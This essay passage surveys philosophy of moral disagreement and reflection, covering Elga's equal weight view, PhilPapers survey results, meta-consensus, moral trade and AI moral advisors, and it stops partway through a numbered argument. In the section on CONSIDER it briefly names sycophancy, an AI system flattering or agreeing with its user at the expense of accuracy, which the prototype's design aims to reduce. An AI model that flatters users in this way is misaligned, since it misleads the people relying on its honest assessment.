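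Robert Fogelin went further in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), claiming that no argument can resolve some disagreements. He thought that people in an ordinary disagreement share enough background beliefs and procedures to know what would settle it, but that in a deep disagreement they dispute that background, so the conditions for arguing productively are missing. His main example was abortion. The two sides can agree on the biology and reason carefully and consistently, and still disagree about whether a fetus has the moral standing of a person, because their answers depend on a network of other beliefs about God, souls and the point of moral rules. Fogelin thought one side might still persuade the other by means other than argument.

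Even if neither argument convinces the other side, an opponent's judgment might count as evidence. A doctor who learns that an equally good colleague has reached a different diagnosis should become less sure of her own. Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) defends a strong version of this idea, the equal weight view. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of horse races, and you have no prior reason to think either of you is better at it. On Elga's view, whenever you disagree, you should put your chance of being right at 50%. If you were entitled to be 70% confident instead, then after a hundred disagreements you could be more than 99.9% sure that you had the better record without learning the result of a single race, which is absurd.

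Elga thinks this doesn't require everyone to suspend judgment on every controversial moral question, although it seems to. He imagines Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and whether rights matter much in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth got most of these questions wrong. So even when Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable about it as she is.

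One can object that Ann has no right to assume her own answers to the related questions, and should set those aside too when she asks how reliable Beth is on the whole cluster. Elga answers that this would remove so much of Ann's moral and political outlook that she would have no definite opinion of Beth's reliability. Beth may be excellent at mathematics, but she and Ann differ on whether that predicts good moral judgment. Ann could check Beth's past results on multiplication problems, but she has no neutral way to rate her on abortion. Two people who share most of their outlook and differ only on abortion and a few related issues have enough common ground to rate each other, and should give each other's views a lot of weight.

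This lets Ann keep her opinion, but Catherine Elgin argues in *Persistent disagreement* that people who dismiss a capable opponent so easily lose a reason to re-examine their evidence and methods. And if Ann mostly trusts people who already agree with her on related questions, she will choose advisors who agree with her too, whether they are friends or AI systems.

The equal weight view also runs into the regress. Brian Weatherson points out that the view is itself a philosophical position that capable philosophers reject, so anyone who follows it should apparently stop being confident in it. Elga later accepted that the view undermines itself unless it includes an exception for itself. He thought the exception was justified because anyone who uses a fundamental method of forming beliefs has to trust that method. That may be true, but it stops the regress with an assumption that the view's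 opponents need not share.

### What philosophers believe

If good arguments gradually persuade people, philosophers' views should converge somewhat, because philosophers spend more time on these arguments than almost anyone else. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2009 and 2020. The table shows the percentages who accepted or leaned towards each view among the 931 faculty members in the main 2009 sample and the 1,785 philosophers who took part in 2020.

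| View | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology (some acts are wrong even if they have the best results) | 26 | 32 |
| Consequentialism (only results matter in the end) | 24 | 31 |
| Virtue ethics (good character comes first) | 18 | 37 |
| Moral realism | 56 | 62 |
| Moral anti-realism | 28 | 26 |
| Cognitivism (moral judgments can be true or false) | 66 | 69 |
| Noncognitivism | 17 | 21 |

All three families of moral theory gained support, but in 2020 PhilPapers, the organisation behind the surveys, changed the answer options to make it easier to choose several. About a third of the 2009 sample had given some other answer to this question, so at least part of the rise probably comes from the new format. The table therefore can't show which theory is gaining ground, but none of them had majority support in either year.

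Metaethics shows slightly more sign of convergence, but the change is small. Support for moral realism rose by about six points over eleven years, while adding students and others to the 2009 sample lowered support by about four. In that wider group of 3,226 people, which according to PhilPapers included 829 graduate students, the figures that Econlib (2009) reproduces add up to 53% for moral realism and 31% for anti-realism.

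The labels are also an unreliable guide to what philosophers agree on. In the comments on Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe*, Marcus Arvan was puzzled that 62% of philosophers supported moral realism when only 31% rejected naturalism about philosophy, because he took most moral realists to be non-naturalists. One explanation is that many of the 62% hold a more modest realism than arguments about deliberation require. Two consequentialists can disagree about the Repugnant Conclusion as sharply as Nadia and Tom do, while a deontologist and a virtue ethicist may want the same rule for allocating kidneys.

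Even perfect data of this kind would leave the main question open. The percentages don't show whether anyone changed their mind because of an argument, since a profession's views can also shift when older members retire and departments hire different people. Students who find moral philosophy pointless seldom become moral philosophers, which may inflate support for realism. The 2009 sample came mostly from leading departments in English-speaking countries. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* describes the ten other departments as comparably strong in analytic philosophy, so the sample tells us little about people trained in other traditions. Most respondents also specialise in something other than ethics. Above all, a majority is evidence for a view only if philosophers tend to converge on the truth. Bourget and Chalmers, in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, say it is unclear whether they do, and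 don't offer their results as a guide to which views are true.

When Bourget and Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2009, they also asked people to predict the results, and found that philosophers had quite inaccurate beliefs about their colleagues' views. So a philosopher's impression that "everyone is coming round" to some moral theory is weak evidence that they are.

### Whether reflection has a single destination

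Carlsmith doubts that each person's idealized values are already fixed. An anti-realist might hope that they are, and that people disagree only because they have reflected too little to work them out. But Carlsmith's reasons for doubt go beyond his novel about egoists, because real people acquire values through accidents. Someone falls in love with a woman who reads the Stoics, moves to her city, picks up Seneca and makes friends with her friends. If he had met somebody else first, he might have come to care about other things. Carlsmith sees no guarantee that even a person who eventually read everything and met everyone would end up with the same values whatever the order.

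Three ways of choosing the right reflection procedure each have a problem. The first is to choose it by what it provides, such as full information. But if facts alone can't tell people what to value, more facts won't resolve every conflict between their values. The second is to use whichever procedure the person herself prefers. She may be torn between several, though, and treating her preference as final means that she can't be wrong about it. If she learned that her favourite method would make her stop caring about her children, she might sensibly blame the method. The third is to use the procedure that she would choose after reflecting properly. This is circular, and a great many procedures would pass the test, including sufficiently thorough brainwashing, because people tend to approve of whatever gave them their current values.

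It is also not obvious how much deliberation is enough. Carlsmith imagines defining a person's values as what ten copies of that person would want after a thousand years of thought. He then asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of copies to check the others' work.

He still thinks that torturing cats or spending his life eating bricks would be a mistake for him, because hardly any plausible idealized version of him would want to do either, even if those versions disagree about much else. But he gives up the idea that they form a single authority. They are more like advisors, and he has to decide which of them to trust.

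Lukas Gloor describes such reflection in more detail, dividing it into an environment, meaning the options a person has, and a strategy, meaning how she uses them. In his favourite environment, she lives somewhere comfortable and has a superintelligent AI advisor. She can talk to simulated philosophers and run experiments on copies of herself, such as testing whether it matters that she read Parfit before or after some other writer. The advisor is supposed to be neutral about values, but Gloor says it can't be completely neutral, because nobody can do philosophy without some method, so it must already be committed to a view of how to reason. The AI in his example therefore has some of the disputed standards built in from the start.

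Reflection strategies range from conservative to open-minded. People with conservative strategies protect some convictions from revision, while people with open-minded strategies wait to form convictions until they have learned much more. Gloor thinks that neither kind is always better, and that any strategy must stop being open-minded at some point to produce an answer.

Setting up the environment also takes judgment. Years alone would distort a person's thinking, but companions would bring their own values. If the outside world is paused, nobody in it needs rescuing, and someone who would have devoted her life to closing factory farms may find the subject less compelling. A person who makes these choices is already forming convictions about what good reflection is. Gloor asks why that person shouldn't trust some of their moral convictions just as early, since most people have more experience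 with moral questions than with designing experiments in virtual reality.

If different runs of the procedure would lead her to different values, Gloor calls her values under-defined, meaning that no unique set of values counts as hers. He thinks we partly discover our values and partly create them. Having under-defined values is no problem for someone who knows about it and doesn't mind, but it is for someone who stays open-minded because she expects the answer to become clear eventually, and who would have reflected differently if she had known that it might not.

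This difficulty is greater for a group. Thirty-two people would have to agree on a reflection procedure before they began, and anyone who could predict the conclusions each procedure would lead to would have a reason to insist on the one that favoured her current views.

### Dai's worry about philosophical reasoning

Wei Dai is interested in this problem because he fears that a powerful civilization could waste most of its future by acting on bad philosophy. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well. Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) contrasts philosophy with mathematics, where a proof can end a debate, perhaps after a few rounds of finding and fixing errors. A philosophical debate may never end, because somebody can always produce another counterargument.

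He compares philosophy to an unusual computer that may keep revising its output. The computer solves a problem if it eventually stops revising and its last output is correct. But an observer never knows whether another revision is coming, so she can't tell when she has the answer. On this view, philosophers could be heading for the truth about population ethics, or could already have reached it, without anyone being able to know.

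This disagreement matters for any plan to have machines do the reasoning. Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and a gradual change in how a person does both as they learn. One approach is to train an AI to imitate people's evaluations and then search for the arguments that score best. Dai thinks this might work, but that nobody can be confident it will, because it leaves out the other two parts and we don't understand what they contribute. One commenter suggested improving models of philosophical reasoning until their conclusions consistently agreed with each other and with those of careful human reasoners. Dai answered that such models could fail on whole classes of problems that nobody had thought to test.

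In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai wondered why almost no one else was working on metaphilosophy. A commenter replied that there may be no correct metaphilosophy, just as there are no correct preferences, and that people reason better when they test their ideas against the world, for instance by building a company. Dai accepted that the first point might be true, but couldn't see which philosophical questions building a company would clarify. The commenter's advice seems sound for questions about how people behave, but it would do little to help Nadia and Tom, because no observation either of them could make would settle their disagreement.

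Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that philosophers choose between theories much as scientists do, by asking which one explains the evidence best and most simply. If he is right, we know more about good philosophical reasoning than Dai allows. But Nadia and Tom could both agree with Williamson and still fail to resolve their dispute, because they disagree about whether her reaction to the two trillion lives is evidence.

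### Replies to the objection

Unlike theirs, many moral disagreements arise because people have different information, have something to gain, or use a word in different senses. These causes are easier to address. The dispute over whether Canada's existing system already covered quality of life was of this kind. How much disagreement would remain once these causes were addressed is an open empirical question. Population ethics suggests that some would, since people disagree about the Repugnant Conclusion even though hardly anyone has a personal stake in it. Blaming confusion is also less neutral than it sounds, because Tom and Nadia each think the other is confused.

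The best answer to the regress is that people can recognise a bad argument without a complete theory of good ones. Lewis Carroll made a related point about logic in 1895. His Tortoise accepts the premises of a simple proof but asks Achilles to justify the step to the conclusion. Achilles adds a premise stating that the step is valid, the Tortoise asks him to justify the step from that premise, and so on without end. Readers generally conclude that a person has to make the inference at some point, and that it is a mistake to demand a defence of every rule before using any of them, rather than that proofs are worthless.

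The same may be true of morals, up to a point. Nearly everybody accepts that an argument is worse if it relies on a false number, shifts between two meanings of "fair", or would justify something that the person making it rejects. These local standards rule out many arguments, and a group can use them without agreeing on anything deeper. They were probably enough for the Canadians to settle whether to add epitope matching, but not whether quality of life should count. Logic is different because almost everyone who sees the inference makes it. Fogelin's claim is about cases where too few local standards remain to decide the question, so easier cases don't refute it.

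In 1984 Parfit gave a more hopeful reason not to draw strong conclusions from the current state of ethics. He argued that religious belief had prevented moral reasoning from developing freely for most of history, and that many people had studied non-religious ethics systematically only since the 1960s. He concluded that it was too early to tell whether everyone would eventually agree, as in mathematics, and that high hopes were not irrational. In *On What Matters* (2011), he tried to hasten agreement by arguing that the best versions of Kantian, contractualist and consequentialist ethics have the same implications, and that their defenders had been climbing the same mountain from different sides.

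The surveys hardly test his prediction, since eleven years is a short time in the history of a subject. But the subject's youth explains slow convergence only if some convergence has begun. Philosophers have come to agree about many conditional results, including the one that Nadia and Tom both accept. In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists who favoured different theories jointly declared that a theory is not inadequate just because it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. They agreed about a standard for judging theories, which someone persuaded by the objection might think impossible. But the declaration shows agreement only among people who chose to sign it, and Nadia presumably would not have.

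### What a failure to converge would mean

People might still disagree after reflecting for a very long time in good conditions. J. L. Mackie, an error theorist, argued in 1977 that even the disagreement we already see counts against objective values. In his example, people seem to approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round, which is easier to explain if moral codes reflect ways of life than if they are distorted perceptions of objective values.

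Robust realists can answer that some people are wrong, as people were about the age of the Earth. This answer is more convincing when the realist can point to the source of the error, such as a slaveholder's income from slavery. It becomes less convincing as conditions improve and the obvious sources of error disappear. Parfit, a committed realist, thought that belief in moral truths would be hard to defend if people would still disagree deeply in ideal conditions, and he devoted much of his later work to arguing that they would not.

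To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone initially gives realism a 50% probability, and thinks lasting disagreement is 50% likely if realism is true and 80% likely if it is false. After observing the disagreement, she should lower her probability of realism to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.40), or about 38%, which is a noticeable shift but doesn't refute realism. Convergence would be ambiguous too, because anti-realists could explain it by shared psychology and culture, or by everybody having listened to the same persuasive advisor.

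For a realist, continued disagreement means that at least one party is still wrong about something important, which is a reason to keep looking, while for an anti-realist it may mean that there is nothing left to find. Some people therefore recommend betting that careful reflection will lead everyone to the same values. If it does, those who refused to reflect have missed out. If it doesn't, no one has lost anything, because every outcome was equally good.

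Gloor rejects the second half of that bet. A person who already cares deeply about something, and has no particular reason to think she is confused, does have something to lose by deferring to a procedure that might arbitrarily replace her values. The bet is reasonable for people who don't yet know what they think. A group whose members hold firm, opposing convictions would need another way to live with the disagreement, such as a compromise, or at least an agreement about what is at stake.

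## Deliberation that does not aim at agreement

People who can't agree on a moral verdict may still be able to agree on what they are arguing about. Dryzek and Niemeyer call this meta-consensus in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006). They think it is a more realistic goal than agreement on the verdict, which is rare in any society with several moral outlooks. In *The Ends of Deliberation* (2007), they propose it as an ideal outcome of deliberation.

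Meta-consensus can concern values, beliefs or options. People may accept the other side's values as legitimate but rank them differently. They may accept that the other side's factual beliefs are reasonable to hold. Or they may agree on which options are open and how those options differ. The Canadians who discussed kidney allocation probably accepted both waiting time and match quality as legitimate values, since almost all of them voted for a rule that combined the two.

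Dryzek and Niemeyer describe a much harder case, a dialogue on HIV/AIDS policy in Colorado whose 60 to 70 participants included gay activists, people with AIDS and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. One activist refused to go on until the group treated AIDS as a public health issue. The Christians thought it was entirely a moral issue, and that treating it as anything else would encourage people to keep taking risks. Everyone wanted fewer deaths, but that didn't break the deadlock. After months of meetings with a mediator, the participants agreed in writing that prevention methods should suit the range of moral perspectives people hold. They consented to moral education in schools, which the activists still disliked, and to sexually explicit material for gay men, which the Christians still disliked.

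The agreement was narrow. The Christians still believed that the state should deny gay people legal protection of their rights. The mediator wrote one of the two published accounts of the dialogue, so the story may be somewhat flattering. But if it is broadly accurate, people can make a joint decision without respecting each other's way of life, as long as each side accepts that the other's values have a place in the policy.

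Sorting out what a dispute is about can also change people's verdicts. Niemeyer studied a jury of twelve citizens who discussed the Bloomfield Track, a road through protected rainforest in northern Australia. Among people who put the environment first, some wanted to close the road, while others wanted to keep it because they believed tourism would build support for conservation. Their disagreement was about facts, although it looked like a clash of values. At the start, none of the five options was the first choice of more than four jurors, but by the end seven jurors favoured closure.

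### Removing a majority cycle

Agreeing on how the options differ can also solve a voting problem that Condorcet discovered. Suppose three people must choose whether to allocate kidneys by waiting time, matching, or a mixture of both, and they rank the rules as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | Waiting time | Mixture | Matching |
| Leo | Mixture | Matching | Waiting time |
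| Marta | Matching | Waiting time | Mixture |

Priya and Marta prefer waiting time to the mixture, Priya and Leo prefer the mixture to matching, and Leo and Marta prefer matching to waiting time. So whichever rule the group adopts, two of the three would rather have a different one. If they vote on two rules first and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

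Marta likes matching best, but she thinks a mixture would be so hard to explain to patients that she would rather use waiting time alone. Now suppose that discussion persuades all three people that the real question is how much weight matching should get. The rules then fall into a line, with the mixture between waiting time and matching. Marta wants matching to have as much weight as possible, so she moves the mixture up to second place. The mixture now beats each of the other rules by two votes to one, even though each person still has a different favourite.

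Rankings like these are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be placed on one line so that each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if an odd number of voters all have single-peaked rankings on the same line, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. The philosopher Christian List calls agreement on such a line meta-agreement, as distinct from substantive agreement about which option to choose. But the group escaped the cycle only because Marta stopped giving weight to her reason for disliking the mixture. If patients really do need to understand the rule, the new ranking may be worse than the old one, even though it removes the cycle.

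*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) tested whether discussion has this effect in practice, using data from nine deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing material, bring them together for moderated small-group discussions and questions to experts, and then survey them again. For each of 13 issues, List and colleagues calculated the largest share of participants whose rankings were single-peaked on a common line. This share rose by about 10 percentage points on average. It changed most, from 52% to 80%, on the question of how towns around New Haven should share tax revenue.

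Participants' agreement on the best option increased on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. Among participants who scored well on a factual test at the end, the share with single-peaked rankings rose by about 15 percentage points, compared with 5 among the rest. This suggests that people were learning how the options related to each other, though those who scored well may have differed in other ways too.

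The average did not rise on the three most prominent issues (the Australian head of state, the British monarchy and New Haven's airport). List and colleagues expected this, because people had already discussed these issues in everyday life. But the starting average of 75% is not far above the minimum, since with three options and no ties, at least two thirds of any group will fit some line. The other ten issues were mostly about electricity in Texas, so the results are weak evidence about disputes as bitter as the one over abortion. They are more relevant to kidney allocation, an important issue that few people have thought about.

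### Agreement for different reasons

Rawls used the burdens of judgment to explain why reasonable people keep disagreeing, and he looked for another kind of agreement. In an overlapping consensus, people with different religious or moral outlooks endorse the same basic principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. He contrasted this with a truce that each side keeps only while it is too weak to do better, and which is likely to break down when the balance of power shifts.

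Jeremy Waldron's example of an overlapping consensus, which Dryzek and Niemeyer quote, is religious toleration. A Christian may support it because each person answers to God for their own beliefs, a follower of Kant because autonomy matters, and a follower of Mill because ideas should compete. Dryzek and Niemeyer object that these people are all liberals already. Waldron doubts that they support the same thing, since their reasons lead to different actions in the very disputes the principle should settle. An overlapping consensus is therefore most secure among people with similar reasons, who need it least. In the Colorado agreement, by contrast, each side accepted measures it still found objectionable.

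### Trading between moral views

Two people can sometimes both gain by their own moral standards without agreeing on any principle. Ord's *Moral Trade* defines moral trade as an exchange that leaves both parties thinking that the world is better or that they have met their obligations more fully. In an example from Effective Altruism Concepts' *Moral trade*, Paul becomes a vegetarian, which Greg cares about a great deal, and in return Greg gives 1% of his income to charities that fight poverty, which Paul cares about. The trade achieves something only if they both keep their word and wouldn't have made these changes anyway.

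In 2021 Toby Newberry and Toby Ord proposed a related method for a person who is torn between moral theories. She imagines a moral parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be right. The delegates bargain and then vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Suppose she gives 60% of the seats to a view on which only humans matter and 40% to one on which animals matter too, and she has to decide what to eat and where to donate. The numbers in the table are invented, and each column measures value by one view's standards.

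| Choice | Only humans matter | Animals matter too |
|---|---|---|
| Eat meat | 1 | 0 |
| Eat vegetarian food | 0 | 10 |
| Give to a poverty charity | 10 | 0 |
| Give to an animal charity | 0 | 4 |

If the delegates don't bargain, the human-centred side has a 60% chance of winning each vote, so it can expect 0.6 × 11 = 6.6. The other side can expect 0.4 × 14 = 5.6. But if they all vote for vegetarian food and the poverty charity, each side gets 10. Both prefer this to leaving the votes to chance, although neither has changed its mind about animals. Under ordinary majority rule, the human-centred delegates would win both votes, get 11 and have no reason to make a deal.

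### Compromise in the long run

In an essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill apply similar reasoning to the far future. They doubt that even superintelligent advisors would lead most people to the same moral view. If robust realism is true, people may find the right view too alien to act on, or avoid learning it. If anti-realism is true, agreeing on a theory would not be enough, because two utilitarians who agree that only pleasure matters could still differ over which experiences are best and what kind of brain or computer produces them most efficiently.

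Moorhouse and MacAskill are not much reassured that nearly everybody values health and wealth today, because these are useful for almost any goal. Once people have plenty of both, their goals will matter more and their plans will diverge. They would expect convergence only if something about the world led very different minds to the same view. For example, the arguments for the correct view might be much stronger than the arguments for any other, or having a good experience might itself incline a person to believe that it is good.

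They find compromise more promising. Even if only a minority reaches the correct view and wants to act on it, that minority can trade with everyone else. Trade works best when groups want different things. People with ordinary ideas of a good society might be content with the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to total utilitarians. A group that values pleasure and a group that values wisdom might create a society whose members have a lot of both. Trade works badly when two groups always want more of the same resources for different, specific uses. For example, two believers who want to devote everything to different gods have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

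Several things could prevent such a compromise. Humanity might go extinct or make an irreversible decision too early. If only a few people hold power, perhaps none of them will have the correct view. A majority might ban something that matters little to it but greatly to a minority. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry most about threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless those who do care hand over resources. On moral views that give suffering more weight than happiness, carrying out even a few such threats could cancel most of what the compromise achieved.

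Because of these considerations, MacAskill raised his estimate of how good the future will be if humanity survives from less than 1% of its potential value to between 5% and 10%. The figures are guesses, but they show that he expects compromise to recover only a small part of that potential value.

### AI tools that preserve disagreement

The Habermas Machine looks for a statement that everyone can endorse, but two systems from 2026 do not. Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues present one of them, CONSIDER, in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026). It is a prototype that argues with one user at a time about subjects such as abortion or immigration. They reject moderation as a measure of its success, because someone who moves from 7 to 4 on an immigration scale may have reconsidered, but may also be tired or deferring to the machine. They want CONSIDER to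 help users understand their own values and where those values conflict with a coherent opposing view.

The user first narrows the topic to a concrete question. One AI agent asks what she believes, why, and how strongly, and then writes a summary that she can correct. Another agent writes a profile of an opponent, including the values on which the opponent won't compromise. It does this before the argument starts, to reduce the risk of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. A third agent argues from the profile and tries to find out whether the disagreement is about facts or values. After the conversation, other models list where the two sides agreed, disagreed or might have agreed.

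Hohnen-Ford and colleagues base the design of CONSIDER on *On Liberty*, and it resembles the substitute for real opponents that Mill wanted teachers to find. But Mill also insisted that people should hear opposing arguments from those who actually believe them, and a language model playing a part is a poor replacement. Sixteen experts who tried the prototype in February 2026 raised concerns that users might come to prefer it to arguing with people, become more entrenched, or just try to win, and that its simulated opponents might represent only a narrow range of moral views. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues had not yet tested whether it clarifies users' values. A reasonable test would be whether users can afterwards describe the opposing view in a way that people who hold it would accept.

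*KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai et al., 2026) describes a system for policymakers that takes a policy question, proposes a list of people the policy would affect, and has language models play them in a debate. Each character has a demographic identity and a set of values. An objection must quote the argument it attacks, and counts as conceded if no character answers it. The final report assesses the proposals by several ethical traditions and by measures such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. If the characters don't agree, the system reports the disagreement as a result, with the reasons on each side, instead of forcing a single recommendation.

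This could keep an official from mistaking a disputed policy for a settled one. But language models make up the characters who disagree, so the debate may omit real conflicts or invent false ones. If the system leaves a group off the original list, no later step can restore its point of view. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn that the output carries the models' biases and is no substitute for consulting the public. They report no results on whether the system's debates match what the people concerned think, or whether officials make better decisions with its help.

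### What a compromise can get wrong

If one side of a dispute is defending a serious wrong, compromising with it preserves part of the wrong. The British Parliament made such a compromise in 1833, when it abolished slavery in most of its colonies. It paid slaveholders £20 million, gave enslaved people no compensation, and required most of those it freed to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" for up to six years.

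A defender of the compromise could say that holding out for better terms might have prolonged slavery. If so, that justifies the compromise as the best deal available, but it does not show that the slaveholders' claims deserved any weight. Meta-consensus has a similar problem, because it requires each side to recognise the other's values as legitimate. Dryzek and Niemeyer accept that it must exclude some values, such as those of the Nazis. But someone has to decide which values to exclude, and people with different moral views will disagree about that too.

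The slaveholders won compensation largely because they had political power, and the terms of a bargain depend on what each side can get without one. Suppose delegates for the human-centred view had 95% of the seats in the moral parliament. They could then expect 10.45 without a deal, so they would no longer accept 10. They might propose eating vegetarian food half the time, which would give them 10.5 and the other side 5. The other side would accept, because it could otherwise expect only 0.7. A theory's power in one person's imaginary parliament at least reflects how plausible she finds it, but power between real groups may have nothing to do with whose moral view is more plausible.

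Those who can't take part have no bargaining power. Forethought's essay points out that much past moral progress came from oppressed groups that protested, went on strike and argued for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and neither can people who might never exist. Engineers might design digital minds never to complain about how people treat them. Anyone who cares about such beings can bargain on their behalf, and this might be enough where helping them requires little sacrifice. But their protection would then depend on how many people care about them and how much those people can offer in return.

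## The case for AI as an aid to moral reflection

A compromise can only be as good as the moral views of the people who make it. Supporters of AI-assisted reflection hope to improve those views, and they start with the ways people fall short of their own standards.

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, point out that people often lack the information they need. Someone who wants to recycle a cup may not know what it is made of or where the nearest bin's contents go. People also apply their principles unevenly. Outbreaks of plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, but HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which kill far more people, did not. The comparison is a little unfair, since quarantine would do little to stop malaria, which mosquitoes spread. And people fail to act on their own judgments, sometimes only because they are hungry and irritable.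 Software could look up the facts, apply a principle the same way every time and, with the right sensors, advise a hungry user to eat before a difficult conversation.

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) names ignorance, confusion and bias as sources of error, and uses kidney allocation as its test case. The Canadians who advised on kidneys lacked some knowledge, because evidence was still coming in, and were perhaps confused, because they argued over the word "fairness". *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) also proposes broadening people's experience by using virtual reality to show them a situation from someone else's position. That might have been the most useful aid for the Canadian group, which had excluded everyone with kidney disease.

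### The artificial moral advisor

Giubilini and Savulescu, two philosophers at Oxford, model their AI moral advisor on an app that finds restaurants. The app maps information about the city and shows the places that meet the user's criteria. The advisor would do the same with moral criteria, such as whether a restaurant serves only vegetarian food or pays its staff properly.

A user could enter her principles directly. If, like most people, she has no explicit moral theory, the software could work out rules from her answers about what is right in various situations. Or she could choose a ready-made version, such as one that Catholic experts set up for people who want to be good Catholics but aren't sure what that requires. The software would then rank her options by how well they meet her criteria.

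In Giubilini and Savulescu's proposal, a panel of moral experts would first set basic filters so that the software never recommends killing or stealing, whatever the user believes. They admit that killing is occasionally right, for instance to defend others, but think such cases are too rare to matter much. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, reply that moral principles conflict every day. A filter against racial discrimination, for example, could block a user who wants to support minority-owned businesses.

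The design borrows from a theory that the American philosopher Roderick Firth published in 1952. Firth explained moral statements in terms of how an ideal observer would react. The observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture them all at once, has no personal interests or passions, is consistent, and is otherwise like a normal person. The advisor would imitate the observer's impartiality, calm and consistency, and would come closer than a human can to its knowledge. Unlike Firth's observer, which gives everyone the same verdict, the advisor would tell users what they ought to do given their own principles.

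That sounds like relativism, which Giubilini and Savulescu reject. They see the conditional advisor as a first step, because its advice could lead people to revise their principles. If it advises a utilitarian to give most of her income to charity, she could do so, soften her principle to require only small sacrifices, or decide that she isn't a utilitarian. This is reflective equilibrium with a machine working out the implications. A Canadian who wanted every kidney to go to the best match could have seen within seconds which patients her rule would leave waiting for ten years. Working out such implications is the most convincing part of the proposal, since the software needs no moral insight to do it.

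In 2017 the advisor was only an idea. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* (2026) describes one that combines several language models.

### Two conversations about meat

Suppose Ines is cooking for guests who expect meat. She cares about animals and the climate, and asks the advisor whether to buy chicken or beef. A beef cow yields more than 200 kilograms of meat and a chicken less than two, so serving chicken means killing far more animals for the same amount of meat. But producing beef emits several times as much greenhouse gas. The advisor scores each option from 0 to 10 on both criteria, where higher is better. These scores are invented.

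| | Animals | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 2 | 7 |
| Beef | 8 | 1 |

If Ines gives animals a weight of *w* and the climate a weight of 1 − *w*, chicken scores 7 − 5*w* and beef scores 1 + 7*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 0.5. At 0.6, beef scores higher, 5.2 to 4.0, and at 0.4, chicken scores higher, 5.0 to 3.8. The advisor might add that lentils would score higher than both.

This saves Ines an evening of research, but the answer depends on a number she had to supply. Liu and colleagues doubt that people have moral values stable enough to enter into a machine, because what people care about most varies with how a situation is described and what they have recently seen. Ines might set *w* at 0.6 after a documentary about slaughterhouses and at 0.4 during a heatwave. Liu and colleagues also argue that this flexibility often helps people respond to new situations, so an advisor that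 removed it would not clearly be an improvement. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024) likewise objects that people's values often change and that they may not recognise all of them. It suggests instead that language models personalised to each user could help people know themselves better.

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object instead that the user doesn't have to follow the reasoning. Ines now knows what to buy, but if the software stopped working she would choose no better than before, and nothing has prompted her to question her principles. They propose an assistant that starts from the user's own answer, asks for evidence and definitions, and looks for fallacies and contradictions. It also tells her what ethicists and most other people think, and can warn her that she is too tired to decide well. Once she has decided,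 it helps her carry out her decision, taking into account the consequences for others.

Suppose Ines tells an AI assistant that eating meat is fine because animals aren't intelligent. It asks what she means by "intelligent", and whether she knows that pigs have learned to move a cursor with a joystick. It also asks whether a human baby, who can't do that, matters less than a pig. Ines says no, and concludes that what matters is whether an animal suffers. The assistant asks how the chickens she usually buys have lived. She doesn't know, so she looks it up, and decides to buy meat only from farms that treat their animals well. Someone else might have answered the question about the baby by saying that being human matters in itself, and gone on buying the same chicken, and the assistant would not call either of them wrong.

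But the assistant is less neutral than this suggests. If it had asked Ines about farmers' incomes or her grandmother's recipes, she might have reached a different conclusion. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, note that checking a judgment for ethical plausibility brings in some moral content. The check includes asking whether the user knows that a value is uncommon, and that question would have been discouraging to the first opponents of slavery. Lara and Deckers also want the assistant to press anyone who appeals to both happiness and respect for persons to name a further criterion that reconciles the two, though many moral philosophers think none exists.

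Lara defends a later version, SocrAI, as neutral. He says that it would impose only standards of good reasoning, and he expects these alone to rule out many widely accepted moral positions. He may be right, since people often base their moral views on false beliefs or vague concepts. But the standards would not rule out Carlsmith's coherent agent that wants to maximise suffering.

### Clay and Ontiveros's argument

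Clay and Ontiveros argue in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI* that AI could change philosophy as much as writing did, even though philosophers are already trained to ask for definitions and look for contradictions. Writing freed philosophers from relying on memory and let them respond to philosophers who had died. Clay and Ontiveros have in mind tools that find and summarise literature, map which claims support or contradict each other, and answer as a Platonist or Philippa Foot might. More speculative tools would translate arguments into formal logic and work out what follows from thousands of premises.

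1. Philosophers with such tools would be much better at finding alternatives to their views, relevant literature and errors in their reasoning, and at producing new ideas, questions and arguments.
2. Philosophers who are better at these tasks are much more likely to hold true philosophical views, or to get further on the way to them.
3. Philosophy progresses when philosophers hold more true views or get further on the way to them.
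4. AI will probably be good enough to give significant help within a decade.
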